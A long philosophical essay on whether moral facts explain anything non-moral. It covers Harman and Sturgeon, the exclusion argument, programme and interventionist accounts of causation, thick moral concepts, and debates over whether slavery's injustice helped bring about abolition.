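Judith Jarvis Thomson, who debated these questions with Harman in *Moral Relativism and Moral Objectivity* (1996), also denied that dependence is enough for explanation. She described a case in which a moral feature of a cause is plainly irrelevant to the effect, and argued that Sturgeon's examples closely resemble it. (She separately argued that an act's natural features leave its moral features nothing to explain.) Sturgeon replies in Dreier's collection that many people say that injustice caused a rebellion or that decency held someone back, whereas by Thomson's own account nobody would say this about her example. His reply shows that the cases strike people as different, but people could be wrong about that.

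By 2006 Sturgeon was cautious about the test, acknowledging that it was controversial whether the counterfactual about the cat was an adequate reply as it stood. He also explained why a critic can accept such counterfactuals but deny that they show anything about causes. For example, a just society would have had to differ from an unjust one in its natural features, and that difference might have been enough to prevent a revolution. He therefore argued separately that critics have not shown that moral properties have no causal role. Majors (2007), in *Moral explanation*, also discusses the test's limitations but still argues that we need moral properties in explanations.

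### Why Woodworth is a better example than the cat

Sturgeon's parallel leaves out an advantage that the proton has over wrongness. If we take away the proton and leave the cloud chamber as it was, no trail forms, because nothing is there to produce it. In the cat example, we take away the cruelty and the wrongness goes with it, rather than taking away the wrongness and finding that the cruelty has gone as a result.

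Viggiano thinks this is the best version of Harman's argument. Physicists detect protons by observing something that protons cause, whereas the bystander detects wrongness by observing what makes the act wrong. Sturgeon's point that both rely on background theories does not answer the argument, because Harman can agree and still say that the physicist's theory includes a claim about what protons cause, while the bystander's includes only a claim about what makes acts wrong.

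But Viggiano also thinks Sturgeon's examples about character escape this objection. Most of us learn what Hitler did and conclude that only a depraved man would have done it, without examining the psychological traits that made him depraved. Similarly, DeVoto could judge Woodworth by the failures of the rescue. In these cases people infer a bad character from its effects, much as the physicist infers a proton from its trail.

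Jobe (1990), in *Sturgeon's Defence of Moral Realism*, argues that Sturgeon fails to make a good case even here, as well as on moral observation and the testing of moral principles. One objection is that Woodworth's vanity, indecision and indifference are enough to explain what he did, and that calling him no damned good adds nothing. Sturgeon answers that Woodworth was no good because he had those faults, so they are not a rival explanation.

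According to course notes from Pomona College, a student suspected that this made Sturgeon's claim true by definition. If "no damned good" just means "vain, indecisive and so on", Sturgeon has relabelled Woodworth's faults without identifying a moral fact. The notes reply that Sturgeon would compare his claim to "water is H2O", which people discovered by investigation and which could in principle turn out to be false. That answers the objection, but he then has to explain how we discover which traits make someone a bad person. Chemists have a well-tested way of finding out what water is made of, and it is much less clear what the moral equivalent would be.

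### Whose judgements, and in which cases?

Nick Zangwill, in the chapter after Sturgeon's in Dreier's collection, accepts that Hitler's depravity explains what he did, but denies that moral facts ever explain moral beliefs. Sturgeon had called it implausible that we would all have believed Hitler depraved if he had not been. Zangwill asks who "we" are, and whether they include the Germans of the pre-war years. What people would have thought of a different Hitler depends on their own moral commitments. A committed Nazi might have thought him depraved if he had protected the Jews. Zangwill adds that even a true counterfactual of this kind need not indicate a causal relationship.

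The point about "we" is correct, but it does little to weaken Sturgeon's argument. He can say that some people's judgements depend on the moral facts and others' do not, as with the two versions of Gilbert. He also thinks it odd to suppose that Hitler's depravity could change world history but could not help change anyone's opinion of him.

Sturgeon develops this point with an example from music. In a book about the conductor Arturo Toscanini, Joseph Horowitz argues that Toscanini was a great conductor, and that much of the American public believed he was, but that his greatness did not explain their belief. Horowitz attributes it to such things as the promotional skills of David Sarnoff, president of the company that sold Toscanini's records, and Americans' insecurity about European culture. He needed a lot of historical evidence to support this. If Zangwill were right that facts like Toscanini's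 greatness never explain people's beliefs in them, Horowitz could have reached his conclusion without any research. Sturgeon also doubts that the publicity could have worked for so long if Toscanini had not been at least a fairly good conductor.

The usual defence also gives the wrong results in some possible cases. Suppose the children had a lifelike toy cat with them and nearly set fire to that instead. Then they would most easily have avoided doing wrong by burning the toy. From the corner, this would have looked the same, and the bystander would still have thought it wrong. Applied this way, the test implies that her judgement about the real cat does not depend on the wrongness of burning it, just because the children had a convincing toy. Physics has the same problem, since another particle might have left a trail that the physicist would have mistaken for a proton's.

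Citing the wrongness of what the children were doing to explain the bystander's thought can also wrongly suggest that she would have had the same thought if they had been doing something else wrong. If they had been buying sweets with money stolen from a neighbour, she would have seen some children buying sweets and thought nothing of it.

A defender of moral explanations might do better to cite a narrower property, such as harmfulness, and to explain a pattern of judgements instead of a single one. The harmfulness of acts may explain one of the patterns psychologists have observed in people's moral judgements about them. Evidence that it does would not show that justice or wrongness explains people's judgements, so each moral property would need its own evidence. A critic could ask whether harmfulness is a moral property at all, since a doctor can establish that a burn harms a cat without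 making any moral judgement.

Sturgeon's reply shows only that many people would make different moral judgements if the moral facts were different, provided that our moral views are roughly right. This refutes the claim that people would make the same judgements whatever the moral facts were. But no counterfactual of this kind can show whether the bystander is responding to the wrongness of burning the cat or only to the cruelty.

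## If natural facts explain everything, what is left for moral facts to explain?

Alice keeps a promise when it is hard to do so. Charles hears about it, comes to think that she is good, and rings the church bells in her honour. This example, from MIT OpenCourseWare slides, raises the question of how someone's goodness could explain something non-moral, such as the ringing of bells. Alice's goodness could explain the ringing if it explained Charles's belief, because the belief explains the ringing. But Charles seems to have formed that belief just because Alice kept her word. The exclusion argument generalizes this thought into a case against moral explanations.

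### The exclusion argument

1. Alice's keeping her promise, together with other natural facts such as what Charles heard and what he thinks about promises, is enough to explain why he believes that she is good.
2. Alice's goodness is not identical to any of these natural facts.
3. If some facts are enough to explain an event, no other fact that holds at the same time helps to explain it, unless the event has two independent explanations. (This is the exclusion principle.)
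4. Charles's belief does not have two independent explanations.
5. So Alice's goodness does not help to explain Charles's belief.
6. The same is true of everything else that people use moral facts to explain, so moral facts explain nothing non-moral.

An event can have two independent explanations. If two soldiers in a firing squad each fire a fatal shot at the same moment, either shot would have been enough to kill the prisoner. But it would be strange if every moral explanation were like this. Baysan (2024), in *Arguing About Moral Causation*, cites Stephen Schiffer, who found it hard to believe that God was such a bad engineer when he considered a similar proposal, that mental events always cause what brain events are already enough to cause.

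In the slides, Alice's goodness consists in what she did. The same argument applies one step earlier if we instead think of her goodness as a trait that led her to keep her promise, and so as an earlier cause of Charles's belief. If her conscientiousness and affection for her friend are enough to explain why she kept the promise, it is unclear what her goodness adds to the explanation.

According to Cline, Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in this way that whenever we cite someone's rudeness to explain something, the features that make the behaviour rude fully explain it. If Donald's shouting "Boo!" upsets his host, for example, the noise and the crowded room upset her, and the rudeness has no further effect. Philosophers call such a property epiphenomenal, meaning that it depends on other things but has no effects of its own. Harman noted in 1986 that someone who thinks moral properties are epiphenomenal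 can accept all of Sturgeon's counterfactuals.

### Does the argument also exclude pains and genes?

Suppose a toothache sends Jane to the dentist. Events in her nerves and brain are enough to explain why she walked there. If the exclusion principle is true, and the toothache is not identical to any of those events, then the toothache had nothing to do with her going. Similarly, a gene would not explain the colour of anyone's eyes, because the atoms that make up the gene and its surroundings would already be enough to explain it.

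This is the parity reply, which Sturgeon used against both Harman and Thomson. According to *Can Program Explanation Confer Ontological Rights for the Cornell Realist Variety* (Field 2010), Sturgeon concedes that moral properties could be epiphenomenal, but asks for a reason to think they are that does not apply equally to chemistry, biology and psychology. A critic who believes in toothaches and genes cannot reject moral explanations just because natural facts are enough to explain what we observe.

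Some philosophers accept the wider conclusion. Jaegwon Kim, who made the exclusion argument famous in the philosophy of mind, held that mental properties are either identical to physical properties or have no physical effects. The parity reply does not refute Kim, but it shows how much one must accept to use the argument against moral facts. Alexander Miller objects that the reply does not rescue Sturgeon's counterfactual test, because epiphenomenal properties could still pass it. Miller is right about this, but the exclusion argument might still be bad.

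The MIT slides suggest what is wrong with it. A pigeon pecks at a crimson dot. The dot's crimson color was enough to make the pigeon peck, but that doesn't show that its redness was irrelevant. If someone trained the pigeon to peck at anything red, it would have pecked at a scarlet dot too, so "because it was red" is the better explanation. Red and crimson don't compete, because anything crimson is also red.

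Baysan makes the point more precise with a test from Karen Bennett. Two causes are independent in the way the soldiers' shots are only if each would have produced the effect without the other. To apply the test to Alice, we ask what Charles would have thought if all the natural facts had been the same but Alice had not been good. If moral facts supervene on natural facts, that situation is impossible. So her goodness and the natural facts are not independent in the way the exclusion principle assumes, and the natural facts do not exclude it as a cause.

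Baysan adds that this only removes an objection. It leaves open whether Alice's goodness helped to cause Charles's belief, because a property can supervene on natural facts and still have no effects. We can test whether redness matters to the pigeon by showing it dots in other shades. The equivalent test for Charles would be whether he also admires people who are good in other ways.

### Many ways of being unjust

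Philosophers who think pain is not identical to any particular brain state usually argue from multiple realisability, the idea that different lower-level states can make up the same higher-level state. An octopus may feel pain even though its nervous system is very unlike ours. Pain also has typical effects, such as making an animal protect an injured limb, and we could not learn what these cases have in common from a description of one animal's neurons.

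David Brink, another Cornell realist, argued that oppression is similar. Sinclair (2011), in *The Explanationist Argument For Moral Realism*, quotes his example of South Africa under apartheid, where racial oppression consisted in particular legal, economic and social restrictions. If the government had imposed slightly different restrictions, there would still have been oppression, and there would still have been protests. Brink thinks that all these possible sets of restrictions have in common only that they are oppressive. He concludes that we explain the protests better by citing the oppression than by listing the restrictions. (Some critics would cite people's *belief* that they were oppressed, which is a different objection.)

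Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit's theory of programme explanation describes how a higher-level property can be relevant in this way even if it does none of the causal work. Suppose water is boiling in a sealed glass flask, and the flask cracks. Particular molecules, not the temperature, broke the glass by striking it hard enough at a particular point. But because the water was boiling, other molecules would almost certainly have broken the glass if those ones had missed. Jackson and Pettit compare the temperature to a computer program, which ensures that certain things happen although the machinery does all the causal work. An explanation that cites the temperature, unlike one that cites the molecules, includes what would have happened if the details had been different.

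Miller suggested in 2003 that Sturgeon could treat moral explanations in this way, but then rejected the idea. Alice's goodness would ensure that she had done something of the kind that impresses Charles. If she had not kept a difficult promise, she might have nursed a sick neighbour, and he would have admired her for that instead. Sinclair accepts that some moral explanations are programme explanations but denies that this establishes moral realism, and he has argued elsewhere that expressivists can use them too.

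The theory fits some moral explanations much better than others. As Sinclair says, it requires that the effect would have occurred whichever of the lower-level states had been present. But if Alice had been good by giving money away anonymously, Charles would not have heard about it, and her goodness would not have affected his beliefs. He might also have admired her for something that was not good, such as ruining a business rival. It seems that Charles would form his belief whenever Alice did something that he knew about and that met *his* standards, which is close to Harman's own explanation.

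Brink's example does better, because many different forms of oppression would probably have led to protests. But a government could oppress people so thoroughly that nobody dared to protest. How reliably oppression produces protest depends on how societies work, and we cannot learn that from the theory of programme explanation.

### Miller and Nelson on a being who knows everything about molecules

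Miller rejected the defence he had proposed, on the grounds that we need programme explanations only because we are ignorant. He asks us to imagine a being who knows everything about how molecules behave, including what each would have done in other situations. (Miller calls this being God, and Field replaces it with a computer.) Such a being would lose nothing by never mentioning the temperature of the water. Similarly, a being who knew all the natural causes of people's moral beliefs, and how those causes would have operated in other situations, would not need to mention wrongness. Programme explanations are useful to us, but Miller concludes that this gives us no reason to include moral properties in our account of what exists.

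Mark Nelson replied in 2006 that this being would still be missing an explanation. It would know that the flask would have cracked even if those particular molecules had missed, and which molecules would have cracked it in each alternative situation. But a list of such facts does not explain why the flask cracks in all of these situations, whereas the fact that the water was boiling does.

Miller, in *Moral Realism and Program Explanation*, replied that Nelson's argument fails. According to Field, Miller's reply depends on how counterfactuals work. "If those molecules had missed, others would have broken the glass" is true if others break it in the possible situation most similar to the actual one. Which situation counts as most similar depends partly on what the speaker has in mind. The being knows this, so it can identify the situation and see which molecules break the glass there, without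 thinking about temperature. Paul Bloomfield objected that the counterfactual does not specify any particular molecules, so the being would need to know that the water was boiling to pick out the right group of situations. Field sides with Miller because the being already knows exactly what the speaker meant.

Nelson seems to be right that knowing what happens in every case differs from understanding why the cases are alike. Someone might know what every shopper in a town would pay for bread in any circumstances and still not see that prices rose because of a poor harvest. Miller's argument also applies to higher-level properties in general. If it were sound, programme explanations could not justify believing in temperature either, so Sturgeon could give the parity reply again. Miller could answer that we have another reason to believe in temperature, since the temperature of the water just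 is the average kinetic energy of its molecules. But only a reductive naturalist can say something similar about goodness.

None of this shows that wrongness unifies its effects the way temperature does. Nelson's defence helps moral realists only where the same effect would have followed from many different ways of being wrong.

### What would happen if someone changed Alice?

Interventionists about causation think that if one thing causes another, changing the first in the right way should change the second (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causation and Manipulability*). Moving a barometer's needle by hand does not change the weather, so the needle's position is not a cause of the weather. The right kind of change is an intervention, which Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, loosely describes as an ideal or surgical manipulation.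 She points out that high-level features can meet this condition for being a cause as easily as physical ones, so interventionists readily count biological, psychological and social features as causes.

It seems at first to count Alice's goodness as a cause too. Suppose somebody persuades her to break her promise for no good reason, and Charles finds out. Then she has not been good, and he no longer thinks she has, so changing whether she was good has changed his belief.

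But we have also changed whether she kept her promise, and perhaps only that mattered to Charles. If a proper intervention had to hold all the natural facts about Alice fixed, supervenience would make such an intervention impossible. The exclusion argument would then return in interventionist terms, and it would apply to pain as much as to goodness.

James Woodward, who developed the leading version of interventionism, thinks this is the wrong way to test a supervening property. It makes little sense to test whether Jane's pain matters by removing it while keeping everything it consists in. Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, argues that his framework allows properties to be causes even if they supervene on other properties without being identical to them. Philosophers of mind still disagree about whether this answer is enough. Gebharter (2024), in *Mental causation,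 interventionism, probabilistic supervenience*, re-examines the interventionist exclusion argument's assumption that mental states supervene on physical ones.

Even if Woodward is right, goodness has a problem that pain may not have. Whether changing Alice's goodness changes Charles's belief depends on how we change it. If she had kept the promise only because someone had secretly paid her, her act would be less admirable, but Charles would not know about the payment, so his belief would stay the same. Similarly, the effect of raising total cholesterol on a person's heart depends on which kind goes up, so doctors do better to cite the particular kind. Perhaps we would also do better to cite Alice's reliability than her goodness.

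### Are "kind" and "oppressive" moral words?

Philosophers call concepts such as *good*, *bad*, *right* and *wrong* thin because they evaluate something without describing it. Thick concepts, such as *kind*, *cruel*, *honest* and *oppressive*, seem to do both. If you hear that Alice is kind, you know roughly how she treats people, but if you hear only that she is good, you don't know whether she is brave, generous or truthful.

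Cline uses this distinction against Cornell realism. His argument goes as follows.

1. Cornell realists hold that moral properties are not identical to any properties we can describe in non-moral terms. To support this by citing moral explanations, they need explanations whose words are evaluative in meaning.
2. Their most convincing explanations use thick words. Kindness encourages friendship, for example, and racial oppression caused protests in South Africa.
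3. Thick words are not evaluative in meaning.
4. So these explanations may be true, but they are not moral explanations.
5. The explanations that remain use thin words such as "good", and they are poor explanations.
6. So Cornell realists must either accept reductive naturalism or rely on their least plausible examples.

The third step comes from Pekka Väyrynen, who argued in 2013 that a thick word conveys an evaluation only because the people talking already share it. In Cline's comparison, two people who distrust genetically modified food are talking about Jim, and one says that he feeds it to his children every day. She has plainly criticised Jim, but "genetically modified" does not *mean* anything bad. Väyrynen thinks that "lewd" and most other thick words work the same way.

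He supports this with a test that linguists use to separate what a sentence strictly says from what its speaker takes for granted. "Anna regrets drinking instant coffee this morning" implies that she feels bad about drinking it and that she drank it. The denial, "Anna doesn't regret drinking instant coffee this morning", no longer implies that she feels bad, but still implies that she drank the coffee. So the original sentence strictly says that Anna feels bad, while its speaker takes for granted that she drank the coffee.

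Suppose two people who disapprove of lewdness are discussing a Madonna concert. One says that the show is lewd, and the other says that it isn't, because nobody undresses. The second speaker denies that the show is explicit enough to count as lewd, but not that lewd shows are bad. The disapproval remains despite the denial, as in the coffee example. Väyrynen concludes that the disapproval is not part of what people assert when they call something lewd.

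Väyrynen thinks that the disapproval is not part of the meaning of "lewd" as a presupposition either. "Anna regrets drinking coffee" presupposes that Anna drank coffee, so nobody can sensibly say that, whether or not she drank any, she regrets drinking it. But a third person can sensibly say that, lewd or not, the show is not bad in any way to do with sexual display.

If he is right, an explanation that uses a thick word can be true whether or not the evaluation the word carries is correct. Police arrested the singer Jim Morrison over his behaviour at a 1969 concert in Miami. If his lewdness led to his arrest, it did so whether or not there is anything wrong with being lewd. Similarly, someone who thinks that nothing is good or bad could agree that kindness encourages friendship.

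Thin explanations do not have this problem, but Cline thinks they explain very little. Mother Teresa's selfless charity explains why she won a Nobel Prize better than her goodness does, since most good people never win one. If we hear only that Midshipman Woodworth was no damned good, we cannot tell whether he was a coward or a bank robber. Brink points out that even scientific hypotheses make predictions only when combined with others. Similarly, if good people tend to keep promises that are hard to keep, and Zenobia is good, we can predict that she will keep hers. Cline replies that her trustworthiness would support the prediction better, because not all good people are equally trustworthy.

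### How naturalists could reply to Cline

Cline assumes that Väyrynen is right without arguing for it, so a Cornell realist could deny that thick words are merely descriptive. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* describes a debate about how they are evaluative. "Lewd" is also a convenient example for Väyrynen, because many people see nothing wrong with lewdness. It sounds much stranger to say that a government, whether or not it is oppressive, is not bad in any way to do with oppression. Väyrynen could say that this sounds strange only because nearly everyone disapproves of oppression, but his opponents could say that the disapproval is part of what "oppressive" means.

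The choice of word can matter a good deal. When Sinclair quotes Brink on South Africa, he replaces "racial oppression" with "injustice" to fit his own discussion. The change doesn't affect his argument, but it could affect Cline's, because "unjust" is harder to read as purely descriptive than "oppressive". A historian might be able to show that a law was oppressive by studying what it did to people, and still have to argue that it was unjust.

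Cornell realists could also appeal to phrases such as "good parents", which are both evaluative and informative. For example, Joan may be well adjusted because she had good parents. Cline answers that "good" in such phrases need not mean morally good, since someone can be a good assassin. It may mean only that a person has the qualities it is rational to want in someone with that role, a meaning that a reductive naturalist can accept.

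Another reply is that thin explanations are useful because they are general. Perhaps goodness tends to lead to a flourishing life, whether it takes the form of courage, honesty or generosity, and we would miss this if we cited only one of these virtues. This would be a programme explanation, and it seems the best reply for anyone who wants to keep goodness itself in the explanation. Cline objects that reductive naturalists could explain the same pattern. They might say that people flourish when they do what they would advise themselves to do if they reasoned ideally.

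The last option is to accept reductive naturalism, which holds that an explanation can cite goodness without using moral words. So Cline's argument counts against one kind of naturalism but doesn't show that moral facts explain nothing.

### Can moral causes show that moral facts are natural?

Naturalists have also used moral explanations to argue against non-naturalism. Sturgeon thought the best reason to accept naturalism was that moral properties seem to have effects in the natural world, and that only natural properties could have such effects. Baysan argues that naturalists cannot easily defend both claims at once.

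His example is the British Post Office scandal. Over two decades, hundreds of local branch managers faced fines or prosecution for theft, fraud and false accounting because of faults in the Post Office's accounting software. Senior managers ignored repeated reports of the faults. Many of the accused lost their homes and businesses, and some died before courts overturned their convictions. When the story became widely known, the public was outraged, and it seems natural to say that the injustice caused the outrage.

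Sturgeon did not think it was true by definition that only natural properties can have effects, and he allowed that gods or angels might have had natural effects if they had existed. Baysan thinks the most likely defence of the claim is that natural events already have sufficient natural causes, which would leave no role for a non-natural cause. But this defence relies on the exclusion principle. If that principle is true, the physical causes of the outrage also exclude injustice as a cause, unless injustice is itself a physical property, which Baysan finds very implausible. Naturalists therefore have to reject the exclusion principle to show that injustice has effects, and then they can't use it to show that only natural properties do.

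Reductive naturalists face the same difficulty. Even if goodness is identical to pleasure, the exclusion principle would still threaten its explanatory role, because pleasure is not a basic physical property. So identifying goodness with pleasure answers the exclusion argument only if there is a separate reason to think that pleasure can explain things.

Naturalists might argue instead that every cause anyone has identified so far has been natural. This argument doesn't rely on the exclusion principle, but a non-naturalist who believes in moral causes will cite the injustice of the prosecutions as a counterexample.

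Baysan prefers the more modest argument that moral properties are real because they explain things, even if they don't cause anything. The injustice of the prosecutions explains why outrage was a fitting response, and their wrongness explains why the Post Office ought to compensate its victims. Non-naturalists can accept both explanations, so neither supports naturalism.

But these explanations do not meet Harman's challenge, because the things they explain are themselves moral, or at least evaluative. Harman could agree that the public was right to be outraged and still explain the outrage by the bankruptcies, the prison sentences, the television series that made them famous, and what viewers already believed about punishing innocent people.

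## Did the injustice of slavery help to end it?

The claim that slavery's injustice helped to end it is the moral explanation that philosophers have worked out in the most detail. But slavery was thousands of years old when people first organised to abolish it, in the late eighteenth century. If it was unjust all along, its injustice cannot by itself explain why they organised then.

### Was slavery worse where people opposed it?

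Sturgeon argued in 1985 that widespread moral opposition to slavery arose because slavery had become worse. That opposition arose mainly in Britain, France, and English- and French-speaking North America, although there were slaves throughout the New World. Sturgeon cited what he called a standard explanation, that slavery in the British and French colonies, and later in the United States, was much worse than earlier slavery or slavery in Latin America. He knew that historians disputed this, but his argument required only that it be a small part of the truth. In *Are ethical explanations explanatory?*, Lewry, Tsai and Lombrozo (2024) discuss a narrower version, that opposition in the United States grew between the Revolution and the Civil War because slavery there became more oppressive.

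The comparison with Latin America owes most to the historian Frank Tannenbaum, who argued in the 1940s that Spanish and Portuguese law and the Catholic Church treated slaves as persons, who could marry and buy their freedom. Later historians objected that planters often ignored these laws. The population figures also count against the idea that Latin American slavery was generally milder. Brazil took in more than ten times as many Africans as mainland North America did, yet by 1860 the United States had more than twice as many slaves as Brazil, largely because births among its slaves exceeded deaths. But slaves in Brazil and Cuba had a better chance of gaining freedom, and some recent historians have defended that part of Tannenbaum's case. Whether slavery was worse in Virginia or in Bahia therefore depends on how one weighs a greater risk of early death against a smaller chance of freedom.

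Britain's own sugar islands are a bigger problem for Sturgeon. Slaves died there about as fast as they did in Brazil, so the severity of slavery cannot explain why a mass movement arose in Britain and not in Portugal. Abolition also did not come first where slavery was harshest. Vermont had hardly any slaves, and according to The New York Review of Books it was the first place in the New World to outlaw slavery, in 1777, while Brazil was the last, in 1888.

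Sturgeon's claim does better on timing. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview about his work on British abolitionism, the historian Christopher Brown says that the Atlantic slave trade grew rapidly in the middle decades of the eighteenth century, and that the movement against it began when the trade was at its height. More people were suffering the injustice than ever before. But Brown doubts that a practice has to become a moral and political issue when it reaches any particular level. His own explanation of the timing, which is about the American Revolution, doesn't depend on slavery having become worse.

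### Cohen's argument

Joshua Cohen's *The Arc of the Moral Universe* (1997) treats the injustice of slavery as a constant pressure, like the weight on a beam that holds for years and then gives way when the wood begins to rot. His account therefore doesn't require slavery to have been worse where people opposed it.

1. Slaves had interests in material well-being, in autonomy (running their own lives) and in dignity (having others treat them as persons who count).
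2. Slavery conflicted sharply with all three interests.
3. This conflict limited how long slavery could last, because it led slaves to resist and other people to object.
4. The same conflict is what made slavery unjust.
5. So the injustice of slavery is part of the explanation of its end.

Cohen says explicitly that the argument concerns the effects of the injustice itself, not only the effects of people's thinking slavery wrong. The argument also gives a believable account of how a moral fact could affect anything, which Harman asked for in 1986. A slave didn't need a theory of justice to mind being whipped, or to work more slowly when the overseer wasn't looking. Slaveholders had to pay for overseers, patrols and troops, and their slaves were a danger to them in wartime. During the American Civil War, for example, hundreds of thousands of slaves fled to the Union side, and many of the men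 enlisted in its army.

Historians have plenty of evidence that slaves resisted. Brown told the podcast 80,000 Hours that slaves did whatever they could to escape their condition, individually and together. Some ran away, some killed the families that held them, and some set up free communities in the backcountry. But Brown also says slaveholders contained this resistance by terror, and a slave who disobeyed might lose an ear or an arm. Of the many revolts in the Americas, only the one that began in Haiti in 1791 overthrew a slave society for good. So the third step is true in the sense that resistance made slavery costlier, but it is less clear that the costs were high enough to threaten slavery.

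### What does the word "unjust" add?

One could accept everything Cohen says about slaves' interests and leave out the word "unjust". Cohen thinks this would lose information about why slavery ended.

Prisons help show what the information might be. Like slavery, they conflict with the interests of the people inside, who resent their confinement and sometimes escape, and states pay for walls and guards. Yet there has never been a mass movement of people outside prisons to free all prisoners, because most people think that at least some prisoners can reasonably be asked to put up with confinement. Cohen's conception of justice, like those of the philosophers John Rawls and T. M. Scanlon, is about what people could reasonably agree to. On this view, to call slavery unjust is to say that slaves could not reasonably have been asked to accept it for the sake of what slaveholders gained. That goes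 beyond saying that slaves disliked it, and it would help explain why people who had nothing to gain from abolition campaigned for it.

So the case for keeping the word "unjust" in the explanation depends mostly on the abolitionists. We would expect anyone whose most important interests were frustrated, justly or not, to resist as the slaves did. If the injustice of slavery explains anything further, it explains the opposition of people such as the Quakers of Philadelphia, who led the founding of the world's first antislavery society in 1775.

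Andrés Luco proposed a more general mechanism in 2019. As Lewry and colleagues describe it, Luco holds that moral facts cause change through people's moral thinking, much as natural facts cause change through natural mechanisms. Unjust conditions sometimes make a society unhappy, which can lead to unrest and then to activism aimed at removing the injustice. Railton had earlier described social unrest as a kind of feedback. Luco distinguishes his account from the view that social change comes merely from changes in what people believe.

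The early steps of Luco's mechanism do not require injustice, since a bad harvest can also make a society unhappy. The last step is more promising because, while hungry rioters go home once they have bread, activists responding to an injustice should keep going until it ends, even if their material conditions improve.

### Would belief in injustice explain as much?

Brian Leiter thinks this approach sets too low a standard. Harman and Sturgeon argued about whether moral facts are relevant to explanations, but realists who appeal to inference to the best explanation need moral facts to figure in the *best* ones. In *Moral Facts and Best Explanations*, Leiter (2001) takes two standards for comparing explanations from the philosopher Paul Thagard. Consilience is the range of different kinds of fact that a theory explains, and simplicity here means relying on few special assumptions. A theory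 that adds moral facts to the world is less simple than one that doesn't, so it ought to explain more to make up for that.

It is hard to say what the injustice of slavery explains that other facts don't. Suppose we know that many people in Britain came to believe that the slave trade was unjust, and that they petitioned Parliament, boycotted sugar and voted accordingly. If we add that the trade really was unjust, we don't seem to learn of any further petition or vote. Leiter also points out that we can define people's interests without moral notions, for instance as what they would want under suitable conditions. Cohen's account of the slaves' resistance would then need no moral facts. Cohen also says that the injustice of slavery explains the abolitionists' convictions "in part". Leiter replies that this supports realism only if it means that the injustice is part of the best explanation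 of those convictions, and he doubts that Cohen has shown this.

Leiter's other evidence is the explanations historians usually give for the end of racial segregation in the American South, which cite three causes. Black Southerners moved north and gained political power in some congressional districts. Black veterans of the Second World War, frustrated when segregation kept them from benefits that the law promised to all veterans, became local leaders of the civil rights movement. Most importantly, segregation embarrassed the United States while it was competing with the Soviet Union for the friendship of African and Asian countries. Thomas Haskell argued, in his account of the end of slavery, that the growth of national and international markets changed people's sense of what they were responsible for and made distant slavery more visible. Leiter allows that this account may be an exception,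 but can't tell whether it depends on slavery having been wrong or only on people thinking it was.

These explanations involve injustice more than Leiter suggests. The veterans were frustrated because officials withheld what they had earned and gave it to others. Segregation was an embarrassment abroad because it disgusted Africans and Asians who heard about it. Neither explanation includes the claim that segregation was unjust, but both rely on people's reactions to the way Southern states treated black citizens, and we can ask why people reacted as they did.

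Brink argues that South Africans who protested against apartheid believed they were oppressed because they were. The government told them where they could live, work and travel, and denied them the vote. Many people would say that the belief explains the protests whether or not it was true, but that leaves out where the belief came from. The South African government often gave a poor explanation of the unrest, blaming communist agitators, as one might if one thought that belief in oppression could spread without any oppression to cause it.

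Leiter thinks this is the same question as Harman's about the cat, and that we can explain moral beliefs without moral facts. He appeals to Freud's theory that conscience is a child's aggression turned inward, and to theories that our moral feelings evolved because they helped our ancestors cooperate. Many psychologists reject Freud's theory, and neither kind of theory is specific enough to explain particular revolts, since people everywhere have a conscience and an evolutionary history. To explain why the people of Soweto rose up in 1976, we have to mention what the government was doing to them.

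Brink is therefore right that belief alone is not enough of an explanation. But Leiter can add the pass laws, the police and the schools to his explanation without adding that any of them were unjust. They then disagree about whether the oppression was something more than these facts, which is the same issue as in the exclusion argument.

### Did anyone need to discover that slavery was wrong?

For most of the history of slavery, people accepted it as a natural and unavoidable part of social life. Nigel Pleasants argues that they did so because practical barriers kept them from conceiving that they could do without it, not because they were ignorant of its moral status. Someone who cannot imagine who else would cut the cane may pity the slaves who cut it and still never think of abolition. Pleasants therefore considers it inadequate to the facts to explain abolition in the most natural way,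 by saying that people once failed to see how evil slavery was and that the abolitionists saw it and acted.

Brown's research supports much of this. He thinks it takes no great moral insight to see that treating a person as a thing is wrong, and that almost every religious or moral tradition has at some point described slavery as against nature. In the 1770s American patriots blamed British merchants for slavery, while the British blamed American planters. Both sides evidently thought slavery deserved blame, yet little changed in the short term. Brown compares this with eating meat today. He thinks most of us know it is cruel and unnecessary but do it anyway because it is what people do.

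According to Brown, people who had long disapproved of slavery finally acted against it partly because opposing it had become useful to them. Slavery had benefited nearly everyone in the British Empire except the slaves, so people mostly kept quiet about it until the quarrel over America gave each side a reason to accuse the other. Quakers had begun to give up their slaves partly to reinforce what it meant to be a Quaker. Thomas Clarkson, whom Brown considers the most important figure in the English movement, was in his early twenties and wanted to make a name for himself. Brown doesn't think these motives made anyone insincere.

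This evidence supports one step of Cohen's argument and weakens another. The argument holds only if the injustice of slavery led people to believe that slavery is unjust, and that belief helped bring about abolition. If people in very different societies felt uneasy about slavery even while they profited from it, that gives some support to the link between injustice and belief, because what those people had in common was slavery itself. The support isn't conclusive, since Brown infers the unease partly from the fact that ancient writers bothered to defend slavery, and people defend many things without feeling guilty about them. The link between belief and abolition looks much weaker, because people held the belief for so long without it helping to end slavery.

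Julia Hermann argues in *The dynamics of moral progress* that changes in belief and changes in institutions are deeply intertwined in cases such as abolition, and she doubts that we can separate them at all. That seems plausible for Britain, where Parliament's abolition of the slave trade in 1807 must have led some people to think that slavery could end.

### Was abolition bound to happen?

Brown says in both interviews that abolition was not inevitable. In one he calls the changes of the nineteenth century very unlikely, given how strong slavery was economically, though in the other he stops short of calling abolition unlikely. He knows of no slave traders or slaveholding societies that simply decided to stop. He thinks slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century, and that no country abolished it independently of the British Empire's example or force. That last claim is too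 sweeping, since Vermont acted a decade before the British campaign began, and the rebels in Haiti freed themselves. But Britain did use its navy and diplomats to end other countries' slave trades, and it might not have if its own politics had gone differently.

Even if Brown is right, injustice may still have played a part, because a cause need not make its effect inevitable. A dropped cigarette can cause a forest fire even though most dropped cigarettes go out, and this one would have too if it had rained that morning. Similarly, the injustice of slavery could have helped to end it, even if it would not have done so without the American Revolution.

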